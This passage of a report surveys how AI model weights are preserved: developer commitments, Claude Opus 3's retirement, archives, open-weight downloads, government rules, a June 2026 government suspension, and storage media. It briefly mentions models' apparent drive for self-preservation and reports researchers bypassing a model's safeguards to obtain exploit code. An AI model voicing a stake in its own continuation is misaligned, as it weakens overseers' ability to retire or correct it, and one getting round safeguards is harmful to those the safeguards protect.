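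The original text also did not say what would happen to the weights if the company failed. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its models to behave, says the company will try to find a way to preserve them even if it ceases to exist. It adds an exception to the original promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete a model.

"Try to find a way" is a statement of intent, and Anthropic has neither named an institution to take the files nor set aside money for the purpose. If the company became insolvent, whoever ran the process would normally have to raise money for creditors, and the newest weights would be among the most valuable assets. A buyer would have good reason to keep those but much less reason to keep Claude 2, and Anthropic's voluntary promise probably would not bind the buyer. It is also unclear whether "the lifetime of Anthropic"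 would continue after a takeover in which another company absorbed it.

An escrow agreement could cover both cases. Anthropic could deposit encrypted copies of its model weights with a library or a specialist escrow company, along with money for their upkeep, and set conditions for their release. Anthropic has not announced such a plan.

There is some public evidence that copies of Claude's weights exist outside Anthropic's own systems. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates for it. Those platforms must have the weights loaded on chips in their data centres to answer requests, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running at a partner. These copies are live replicas, and the partners have commercial reasons to delete them once customers move on. How much control Anthropic keeps over them is not public.

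### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic released it in March 2024, announced its deprecation in June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026. On 25 February, Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it was keeping the model available despite retiring it. Paying users could still choose it on the Claude website, and developers could apply for API access.

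Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, because its answers in a retirement interview included wanting to keep sharing "musings, insights, or creative works". The company arranged for the model to write weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it.

Anthropic said it chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it and found its character unusual. It did not promise to do the same for other models. Anthropic had retired seven more versions by the end of November 2026, and *Model deprecations* mentions no continued access to any of them. Its December text says only that Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

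The Opus 3 case is weak evidence about backups because Anthropic never took the model completely out of service, so nobody had to find the stored files, rebuild the software around them and check the result. Restarting old models that have gone offline would test those steps. A commenter under *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested doing this from time to time because of the models' apparent drive for self-preservation. The commenter estimated that a monthly run would need negligible computing unless the supporting software proved hard to reinstall. Finding out whether it is hard to reinstall would be another good reason to restart the models, preferably while the engineers who wrote the software still work at Anthropic.

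### What other developers have said

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 1 May 2025, as the company was removing GPT-4 from ChatGPT, he wrote a farewell to the model, saying OpenAI would "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians", according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He did not say which historians or when, and he did not mention any other model.

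One hard drive would be a poor archive, if Altman meant that literally. At the 1 percent yearly failure rate used earlier, it has about a one in four chance of failing within 30 years, and real drives fail more often as they age. Altman may have been speaking loosely, and OpenAI very likely has other copies of GPT-4. But his remark is not a policy, and it does not bind the company or his successors.

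The difference mattered to some users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025. Lify, an independent developer, posted *Request for Transparency Regarding GPT-4o Deprecation Process* on the company's forum, asking whether it would store the weights or delete them. Lify wanted only disclosure, not access, and proposed that OpenAI publish a policy on retired weights and document each major model before withdrawing it. Lify argued that historians and sociologists will want to study how people first came to use AI on a large scale, and that much of this happened on GPT-4o. The thread shows no reply from OpenAI.

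Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral do not appear to have made any comparable promise publicly. When Anthropic made its commitment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that its steps were "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". That seems to have remained true through 2026.

All five of these other companies have published weights for at least some models, however, which allows outsiders to preserve them.

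| Developer | Public statement about keeping retired weights | Examples of weights anyone may download |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will keep all released models for at least the company's lifetime | No Claude model |
| OpenAI | Altman's remark about GPT-4 | GPT-2, gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | None known | Gemma models |
| Meta | None known | Llama models |
| xAI | None known | Grok-1 |
| Mistral | None known | Mistral 7B and others |

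The right-hand column is mostly a list of smaller or older models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in two sizes in August 2025, was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, which came out between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, so their survival depends on OpenAI and any partners that hold copies.

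As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have a vault, bunker or dedicated off-site archive for its weights. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because large companies commonly keep off-site backups and a developer with a vault would have security reasons not to advertise it. But outsiders cannot count on a vault existing just because the models are valuable. South Korea's government did not back up G-Drive, even though a whole ministry kept its work there.

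### The Gen AI Archive in St. Gallen

Public institutions have begun to collect models too. In May 2026, a new foundation called Internet Archive Switzerland announced the Gen AI Archive, a joint project with the University of St. Gallen under the computer scientist Damian Borth. The foundation is legally independent of the Internet Archive in San Francisco, the non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

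Reports differ on what the project collects and how far it has got. The Internet Archive's announcement says the partners "aim to begin archiving AI models". Swissinfo's *St. Galler Stiftung archiviert KI-Modelle*, a news agency report in German, says they have already started archiving publicly accessible language models and eventually want to archive all of them, present and future. heise online's *Humanity's Memory* says the archive wants to preserve both the models and the results they produce. None of the three names a model in the collection, gives the collection's size or mentions weights.

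"Publicly accessible" could mean models that anyone can use, or only those whose weights anyone can download. Anyone can use ChatGPT through a website, for example, but only OpenAI can copy its weights. If the archive intends to cover both kinds, it could record only questions and answers from closed models unless their developers hand over the weights, and no developer has announced that it will. The archive could store complete copies of open-weight models, and heise online's account suggests that it intends to.

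The foundation's director, Roman Griesfelder, told the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA, in a report carried by Swissinfo, that the aim is to let researchers and the public reconstruct how language models developed, including their prejudices and the social trends they reflected. Recorded answers would partly serve this aim, but a researcher in 2050 could read what a 2026 model wrote about immigration only if somebody had asked it at the time. With the weights and working software, the researcher could ask new questions, vary the wording and examine the network's internal activity. The archive would therefore be much more useful if it stored weights, but the public evidence does not show whether it does.

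The foundation has a second project that is closer to protection against disaster. It wants Switzerland to become a digital refuge for archives threatened elsewhere by war, political unrest, lack of money or natural disasters, possibly by keeping copies on Swiss servers. Griesfelder planned to discuss the details at a UNESCO conference in Paris in November 2026. The announced plans concern documents, but the same approach could work for model weights.

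Switzerland's national museum of communication is adding a full copy of the July 2026 version of Apertus to its collection, according to *Museum für Kommunikation*, an article on the Swiss media news site persoenlich.com. Apertus is an open large language model developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and the museum says this openness allows it to keep a complete copy. It wants people in future to be able to generate answers based on the state of knowledge in 2026 and compare that year with their own. The museum believes it is the first in Switzerland to collect a large language model, and possibly one of the first anywhere.

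The museum is responsible for a specific version of Apertus in its collection. Apertus is not a frontier model, however, and running 2026 software on later machines will be a long-term problem. Scientists have a similar arrangement for smaller biology models, used for tasks such as microscopy and predicting the shapes of proteins. *BioAIrepo*, a pilot repository at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), accepts weights along with descriptions of each model and links to its training data. Frontier language models have no public repository like it, apart from commercial hosting sites such as Hugging Face.

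### Downloads as an unplanned archive

The most widely scattered copies of frontier models are probably the ones that outsiders have downloaded. When a developer releases weights openly, universities, companies and hobbyists in many countries save them, some on drives that are unplugged most of the time. No single account controls all the copies, so an attacker would find it very hard to delete every one. In these respects, the downloads of a popular model may meet the previous section's test of separation better than a company's own storage does, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

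Numbers make up for a great deal of carelessness. If N people hold a complete copy and each has a probability q of still having it, intact, after some period, the chance that at least one copy survives is

S = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If only one holder in a hundred still has a good copy after 20 years (q = 1 percent), the chance that at least one copy survives is about 99.996 percent with 1,000 holders and about 18 percent with 20 holders.

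Large models are closer to the second figure than their download counts suggest. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 TB, which takes about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and few people have a machine that can run it at full size. Many people who use such a model rent access from a hosting company and never download it. Smaller models, and compressed versions of large ones, are much more common on private drives.

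The formula also assumes that holders lose their copies independently. In practice, many delete an old model at about the same time, because a better one has come out. A 1.4 TB file is an obvious one to delete when a drive fills up. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone can find the surviving copy, either. A copy on an unlabelled drive in somebody's attic is of little use to a historian or a government.

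Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database, wants people to make sure that publicly released weights "do not get lost". On his blog, under the name antirez, he argues that the web loses old pages, personal blogs, scientific papers and early digital art every year, and that trying to preserve everything will fail because it takes a lot of work and earns no money. Large language models hold a rough, compressed version of much of this material, and he considers saving their weights a much simpler task. He also calls for support for the Internet Archive and would like AI companies to include its collections in their training data.

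Sanfilippo's example is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, which he describes as a lossy compressed view of the internet. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60 TB of text at four bytes per token, while its 671 billion parameters take up about 0.7 TB. The weights are therefore some 85 times smaller than the text, and the model cannot reproduce most of it word for word. It can explain how photosynthesis works, which thousands of pages describe, but it may invent the contents of a blog that appeared once. Sanfilippo accepts this and argues that an unreliable record is better than none. His argument is reasonable for common knowledge but much weaker for the personal pages whose loss he regrets most.

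Publishers can withdraw models from hosting sites, a risk that is easy to miss while anyone can download them. In April 2024, a group of Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and took it down almost at once, saying they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights soon uploaded them again. In August 2024, Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face without a public explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy.

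Both models survived because they were popular and other people already had the files. An obscure model might have disappeared. The cases also show that a developer cannot easily recall released weights, which is a disadvantage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Some people argue that certain weights should not survive at all.

A re-uploaded copy also needs checking, because the uploader could have altered the weights or added malicious code. Hugging Face shows a checksum for each large file, and anyone who saved those checksums can compare later copies against them. If the original page disappears and nobody kept the checksums, someone with two slightly different copies may be unable to tell which is genuine. A volunteer or a library could prevent this with little effort by recording the checksums of every major open-weight model and publishing them in several places.

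### How far behind the public copies are

If every closed model disappeared, the public would still have a strong one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models by comparing benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released a month earlier, and it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

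On these figures, the downloaded copies are roughly as capable as the best public closed models were in early September 2026. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers use internally or have not finished testing.

The gap between open and closed models could widen again, because it depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. A company can change its policy and stop publishing new ones, and its existing open models would then fall behind as closed models improved. Even the models already released can be downloaded only while somebody hosts them.

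Three months is a small loss for someone who needs a capable model after a disaster, for example to help repair a water system or translate technical manuals. Kimi K3.1 Pro would do nearly as well as a closed model, if there were a machine to run it on. But it couldn't replace a specific closed model for someone who needs that one, such as a historian studying what millions of people read on ChatGPT in 2025. The historian needs GPT-4o, and only OpenAI can say whether it still has the weights.

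## What governments require and hold

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers to keep any model. Since 2024, legislators and security agencies have written rules and advice about weights, nearly all of it meant to prevent theft and tampering. A few frontier models also run on governments' own secure systems. Estonia keeps a copy of its most important state records in Luxembourg, and a similar arrangement might work for weights. In June 2026, a US order cut users off from two models, although their weights were intact.

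### Laws on frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the hypothetical $500 million run described earlier would qualify. A company that trains such a model and takes in more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must also explain how the company stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring its unreleased weights without permission. The law does not address accidental loss, so a developer would break no duty under it if a fire destroyed the only copy of a model. An intruder who wiped the files might count as having altered them, though the legislators seem to have had tampering in mind.

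Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under the law's clause on weights, theft or tampering counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show compliance, focuses mainly on preventing theft, though a regulator might interpret the Act broadly enough to cover backups. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files and restrict who can copy them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

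The register would help anyone planning backups, because it would show whether a company has only one copy. But the code sets no minimum number of copies. It does require signatories to keep a model's documentation for ten years after release, even if the model itself is lost before then.

Regulators have more experience of making companies destroy models than of making them keep any. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Such an order would normally extend to backups, including any stored abroad. Parties to American lawsuits, however, must preserve relevant evidence, which could include a model at the centre of a copyright case, but only until the case ends.

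### Official advice on backups

The most direct government advice on archiving weights is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own machines, mainly defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, according to the NSA (2024) press release.

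The agencies tell these operators to make an encrypted copy and a hash, a type of checksum, for each release of a model. The copy goes into a tamper-proof archive, and the keys and hashes go into a separate vault, so that a thief who breaks into the archive cannot read the copy. If an operator finds that someone has altered the weights in use, it can restore the archived version.

This would protect well against tampering but less well against disaster, because the agencies do not recommend a number of copies, a distance between them, or a test that one can be restored. The only recommendation in their disaster recovery section is to use backup storage whose contents nobody can change, especially for log data.

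The next recommendation could even endanger a backup. The agencies want operators to erase models and keys automatically and irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes them. That makes sense for temporary copies, but if the erasing program could reach the archive's only key, one mistake would make the archived weights unreadable. An operator who follows both recommendations should therefore keep the erasing program separate from the archive.

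A list of security measures from RAND, an American research organisation, has 19 entries on model weights, one of which is that developers should back up weights regularly and store them in secure locations. RAND links this entry mainly to theft and tampering, and its explanation mentions preventing unauthorised access and replication before recovery. Backups help with recovery but don't prevent theft. RAND's better-known scale of security levels, up to SL5, also concerns theft, and in 2024 RAND advised developers to limit the number of systems that hold copies.

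The US government has much fuller backup rules for its own computer systems, though none are specific to AI weights. They are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal agencies must use. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a failure would do, and a companion document sets the minimum controls for each rating. The table applies some of these controls to a stored model.

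| Control | Minimum for | What the agency must do | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System backup | All systems | Back up user data, system data and documentation | Save the weights, tokenizer, code and instructions |
| Testing of backups | Moderate and high | Check that backups are readable and intact | Decrypt a copy and compare its checksum |
| Trial restoration | High | Restore selected functions from a sample of backups | Load the model and ask it recorded test questions |
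| Alternate storage site | Moderate and high | Keep copies at a separate site with equivalent security | Build a second vault as secure as the first |
| Alternate processing site | Moderate and high | Arrange somewhere else to resume work | Reserve suitable chips at another site |
| Two-person deletion | None; optional | Require two qualified people to destroy a backup | Stop one insider from deleting a copy |

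A developer that followed every row would have better protection than any leading company has publicly promised. But NIST lets each agency decide how often to back up and test, so an agency could comply with a schedule that is too slow to catch damage. The second site must also be as secure as the first, which is expensive for secret weights because a cheap storage unit in another state would not qualify.

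In its catalogue, NIST advises agencies to choose the distance between sites according to the threats they face, but adds that separation is "less relevant" for hostile attacks. That is true of hacking, because a hacker can reach two connected sites equally well however far apart they are. Distance does matter for drones and missiles, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain found.

Federal agencies must follow NIST's controls, and so must companies that sell them cloud services, through an approval scheme called FedRAMP. A developer that sells agencies access to its model under FedRAMP must be able to recover the service, so it probably keeps extra copies of that model. The scheme does not cover the developer's retired models or the checkpoints of its next one.

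### The copy at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In January 2025, the lab announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI planned the deployment with Microsoft.

In May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so carrying the files by hand made sense. On 28 August, the laboratory reported that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers there share it with the two other main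 nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

This copy has some of the qualities of a good backup, though neither side has described it as one. It is about 1,500 km from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and an intruder who took over the company's systems could not delete it remotely, because the two networks do not connect. It is also beside chips that can run it. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA processors with graphics chips, and if each has 96 GB of fast memory, as the standard version does, a 1 TB model would need 11 of them. If every other copy of o3 disappeared, the three laboratories could probably go on using theirs.

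Getting the model back to OpenAI might be much harder. American security rules generally treat a storage device as classified once it has been connected to a classified machine, so officials would have to determine that a drive held no secrets before the laboratory could send it to San Francisco. Vox reports that results from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests are now used to train AI, and a version of o3 trained on such data might reveal some of it. The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could ask for a copy or whether the government could keep the model if the company failed.

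Los Alamos is a poor place to keep model weights safe in a war. It makes the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, so an enemy is more likely to target it than an ordinary data centre. Wildfire is also a danger. In May 2000, one destroyed the homes of about 400 families in the town.

The copy is also becoming outdated, as OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3. Supercomputers at the laboratory now last about three to five years, so it will probably retire Venado, built in 2024, by 2029. The laboratory could keep the weights for longer, since it already stores some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tape, but there is no public sign that o3 is on those tapes.

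### Other models in government hands

Several other frontier models run inside secure government systems, though contractors usually operate the servers. In 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 into a cloud service for American intelligence agencies that has no link to the internet. Later that year, Palantir and Amazon made Claude available to US defence and intelligence agencies. Each installation needs a copy of the weights, and that copy might well survive an attack on the developer's ordinary data centres. As with o3, these copies are for officials to use, and a contractor may delete an old version when a new one arrives.

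Governments can test a model without holding a copy of it. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, a June 2026 post about its dispute with the US government, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models to run their own evaluations, but did not promise to hand over weights. The European Commission can likewise demand access to a model to evaluate it under the AI Act. Evaluators who use a model through the developer's servers lose access when those servers stop.

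No government is publicly known to hold a frontier model in escrow. The clearest cases of public ownership are models that public institutions trained themselves, such as Switzerland's Apertus, and those are well behind the frontier.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonian diplomats used to carry hard drives of critical state data to the country's embassies, much as OpenAI's courier carried o3 to New Mexico. ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* quotes Allan Allmere, an Estonian official, on this practice: "we're very much a digital state, so why are we doing this manually?" Estonia runs most of its public services online and has a 294-kilometre border with Russia. In 2007, it suffered 22 days of cyberattacks, which its authorities later linked to Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonians began seriously discussing how the state could keep its records in a war.

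The replacement, which Estonia calls a data embassy, is a room of servers in a Luxembourg data centre. The two governments signed an agreement in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, annexed the text to the bill approving it. The agreement, which ComplexDiscovery (2022) also reproduces, requires Luxembourg to supply working premises and Estonia to pay a lease, and gives Estonia's authorised representative a right of access. The premises are inviolable in the same way as a regular embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission (Euronews, 2019).

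Because of the treaty, Estonia's data stays under Estonian control, unlike an ordinary foreign backup. A company that copies its data to a cloud region in Luxembourg protects it from a war at home, but a Luxembourg court can still order the cloud provider to hand it over. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told ITPro that such backups remain "entirely subject to the host nation's courts, laws and warrants".

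Estonia has also set up its copy in Luxembourg so that nobody in Estonia can delete it remotely, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of *Politico*'s reporting. Allmere said this would hold even if someone put a gun to his head or an invader captured Estonia's own data centres.

The copy includes the population register, the land register and the country's laws. e-Estonia, the government's promotional site, says the servers can run the most critical services as well as hold backups. Estonia is now trying to run much more of the state from abroad. UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate from abroad in case of occupation* reports that officials are building applications on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as the state's own, and moving the system to the embassy and other places in Europe. Allmere added that the data must stay understandable and usable for decades, which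 is also the hard part of archiving a model.

Luxembourg also hosts data for Monaco and some countries it will not name. Britain and Norway have announced work on storing each other's data, according to RMF24's *Estonia szykuje cyfrowy plan awaryjny na wypadek rosyjskiej okupacji*. Ukrainian law required government data to stay in the country, but after the 2022 invasion made its data centre a target, the government temporarily changed the law to let data leave.

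### Could a data embassy hold weights?

Storing weights this way would be easier than storing a state's records. Estonia's registers change every day, so the Luxembourg copy needs constant updating, while a finished model needs only one delivery. The ban on remote deletion would work for weights too, and would protect them from someone misusing an account, which distance alone does not. It would also slow down a developer with good reason to destroy a model, such as a court order, since someone would have to travel to the site.

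Running the model there would be much harder. A land register works on ordinary servers, but a large model needs expensive AI chips, and serving millions of people takes many thousands of them. A weights embassy would probably be an archive, and engineers would restore the model somewhere else.

The legal protection is the hardest part for a company to reproduce, because only governments can sign such treaties. Anthropic could rent a vault in Luxembourg, but a local court could order it opened, and creditors could try to claim its contents if the company went bankrupt. To get immunity, the company would need its own government to negotiate a treaty and take the copy of the weights under state protection. That government would then have a say in who could access it.

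American export law complicates storing backups abroad. Under the general rules, sending unclassified data abroad does not count as an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and it does not go to certain countries, such as Russia. A developer could probably use this rule to store encrypted weights in Luxembourg and keep the key in the United States. But a disaster that destroyed the American copies might also destroy the key, and sending the key abroad could make the arrangement an export.

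### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic learned in 2026 how far such controls could reach. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later, Anthropic received a US government directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

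The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same. On 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos for some American organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that officials lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and that customers got it back the next day.

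No data was lost, so in engineers' terms the recovery point was perfect, but the recovery time was more than two weeks. More copies would not have shortened it, because the order restricted who could use the model. A copy in Ireland would have been as useless to customers as one in Virginia. The order could also have made a foreign copy harder to maintain, since Irish staff, as foreign nationals, could not have run the model to test it.

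The service also changed slightly when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user might therefore have noticed a change in the answers even if the weights were identical.

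Customers had few good options while they waited. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among companies that had begun to rely on the models. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, a security executive suggested that companies relying on one model consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models, some of them on their own machines. A customer that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it through a shutdown like this one, because the developer can't turn it off. The government could still ban its use, but it would have to enforce the ban against each user.

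The government could issue another such order. Fortune (2026) wrote after the reversal that investors still faced the risk of the government turning Anthropic's models off "whenever it sees fit". At the government's request, OpenAI had just limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. In the meantime, a developer could limit the damage by building a reliable check of customers' nationality, so that a similar order would cut off only its foreign customers.

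## Storage media and hardened sites

Most storage media either fail within a few decades or outlast the machines that read them, so model weights can be lost even if no government order cuts off access to them, as one did in the Fable 5 episode. To keep the weights for longer, their owner must either copy them to new media every few years or choose a medium that lasts, and must store them somewhere safe.

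### Disks, tape and film

A flash drive stores each bit as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard for consumer drives requires a worn-out drive to keep its data for only one year without power at 30 °C. A drive written once and then stored would normally last much longer, but manufacturers do not promise decades. Hard disks store data as magnetic patterns, which fade slowly, but their motors and lubricants age. Sabliński and Trujillo (2021), in *Piql. Long-term preservation technology study*, assume that owners replace the disks every three to five years. Both worked for Piql, a Norwegian company that sells a competing medium, though the figure is a common one.

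Organisations with large archives mostly use magnetic tape, usually in the Linear Tape-Open (LTO) format. A standard cartridge of the tenth generation, LTO-10, holds 30 TB. Manufacturers generally quote a life of 30 years in a cool, fairly dry room, though GitHub's 2022 post *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* calls this lifespan "notional". Compatible drives may become unavailable before the tape degrades. An LTO-10 drive cannot read an LTO-9 cartridge, and earlier drives read only one or two generations back, so reading a 2026 cartridge in 2056 will probably require a working 2026 drive.

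Piql's film stores data as a picture. A chip with more than eight million tiny mirrors directs green light at 35 mm black-and-white film, and each mirror controls one dot. The dots come in four shades of grey, so each one records two bits, and a frame holds about 2 MB. Piql says a full reel holds 120 GB across roughly 65,000 frames. The dots cannot be changed once the film is developed.

Reading the film requires only a camera that can photograph the dots sharply enough and a computer that can decode the images. Piql publishes the decoding software and prints its source code and the frame layout on the film, as text that a person can read with a lamp and a magnifier. A tape cartridge carries no instructions for building the drive needed to read it.

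### Where the lifetimes come from

No one has kept polyester film for even a century, so every claim of 500 years or more is an extrapolation. Laboratories heat samples to make them decay faster, then use the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature:

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ R) × (1 ÷ T_store − 1 ÷ T_test)]

E is the energy barrier to the decay reaction, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and the two temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 100 kilojoules per mole, one year in an oven at 80 °C does as much damage as about 1,070 years in a room at 20 °C. If E is 80, it does only as much as about 260 years. Laboratories estimate E by testing at several temperatures, but an error of 20 kilojoules per mole changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of about four.

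That sensitivity may help explain why published lifespans for the same kind of film differ so much. In The Broadcast Bridge's *Film preservation for 500 years on film*, Piql's head, Rune Bjerkestrand, said that tests by Norner, a Norwegian polymer laboratory, supported at least 500 years, and that studies by the Image Permanence Institute predicted about 1,200 years for polyester media. Sabliński and Trujillo give more than 1,000 years and cite a later Norner report from October 2021. The Arctic World Archive, the best-known vault for this film, promises 2,000 years on its website but cites no test there.

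The 500-year and 1,000-year figures are more credible than advertising because an outside laboratory did the tests, although Piql commissioned and reported them. The figures apply to film stored in good conditions. Piql recommends a temperature of at most 21 °C and a relative humidity of 20 to 30 percent, with little variation over a day. Oven tests do not measure damage from flooding or careless handling.

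### Glass, ceramics and other prototypes

Microsoft's Project Silica uses lasers to write data into panes of glass 2 mm thick. GitHub (2020), which Microsoft owns, described the glass as resistant to water, heat and electromagnetic interference, and said it would last "upwards of tens of thousands of years". The project wrote 6,000 popular software repositories to glass as a demonstration. Microsoft does not appear to sell the system.

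Scientists at the University of Southampton have made what they call a 5D memory crystal, which records data in the size, orientation and position of tiny structures inside glass. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* reports that they have stored a human genome on one. The scientists claim that the method could store up to 360 TB per disc. The German company Cerabyte writes data on ceramic-coated glass and claims a lifespan of more than 5,000 years.

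Another candidate is a plastic ribbon that records holograms and would fit into cartridges like those for tape. TechSpot's *Holographic ribbon set to challenge magnetic tape* gives the ribbon developers' targets as 200 TB per cartridge and a 50-year lifespan. Reading any of these media requires a specialised optical instrument, which few people own. An AI developer with weights to store today should probably treat them all as experimental.

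| Medium | Capacity | Lifetime and its basis | Storage conditions | Needed to read it | On sale in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | Over 100 TB for the largest | At least 1 year unpowered when worn out; industry standard | Cool, with power now and then | Computer with a matching connector | Yes |
| Hard disk | Over 30 TB | 3–5 years; usual replacement age | Dry and steady | Computer with a matching connector | Yes |
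| LTO-10 tape | 30 TB | 30 years; manufacturers' figure | About 16–25 °C, 20–50% humidity | LTO-10 drive | Yes |
| piqlFilm | 120 GB | 500 to over 1,000 years; accelerated ageing | Up to 21 °C, 20–30% humidity | Camera or scanner, and a computer | Yes, usually as a service |
| Project Silica glass | Several TB per plate | Tens of thousands of years; developer's figure | Few limits claimed | Specialised microscope and software | Apparently not |
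| Ceramic-coated glass | Not settled; prototypes | Over 5,000 years; developer's figure | Few limits claimed | Specialised optical reader | Not as an ordinary product |
| Holographic ribbon | 200 TB target | 50 years; developer's figure | Not published in detail | Specialised optical drive | No |

### One terabyte on film and on tape

The 1 TB model fills 8.3 reels of film, so it needs nine, which make a stack about 43 cm high in their boxes. The same model takes up about 3 percent of one tape cartridge.

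Film is also slower than tape. The piqlWriter records 40 MB a second, so recording the model takes almost seven hours. Developing takes about 32 minutes a reel, or nearly five hours for nine. A technician then checks the film by scanning it at 24 MB a second, which takes another 11.6 hours. With one machine for each step and no overlap, the job takes about a day. An LTO-10 tape drive would write the model in 42 minutes at its top speed of 400 MB a second.

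| | piqlFilm | LTO-10 tape |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 1 TB model | 9 reels | 1 cartridge |
| Writing | 7 hours, plus 5 hours of developing | 42 minutes |
| Reading it all back | 11.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| One copy of a 12 TB checkpoint | 100 reels | 1 cartridge |
| Writing the checkpoint | 3.5 days, plus 53 hours of developing | 8.3 hours |

Tape is the better choice for checkpoints and training data. For a finished model, a day's work is worthwhile if the film then needs no attention for centuries. With tape, somebody has to copy the data to a new generation every decade or two. A company planning to exist for only 30 years may never benefit from film.

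A developer that does not want to send its weights to Piql can buy its own writer, though Piql quotes a wait of at least a year. Or it can encrypt the files first and use Piql's service.

### Error-correcting codes

Film gets scratches and tape loses patches of its coating, so both need spare data from which a computer can rebuild the missing parts. The simplest method is to store everything twice. Piql and compact discs use Reed–Solomon codes, which can repair more damage with less spare data.

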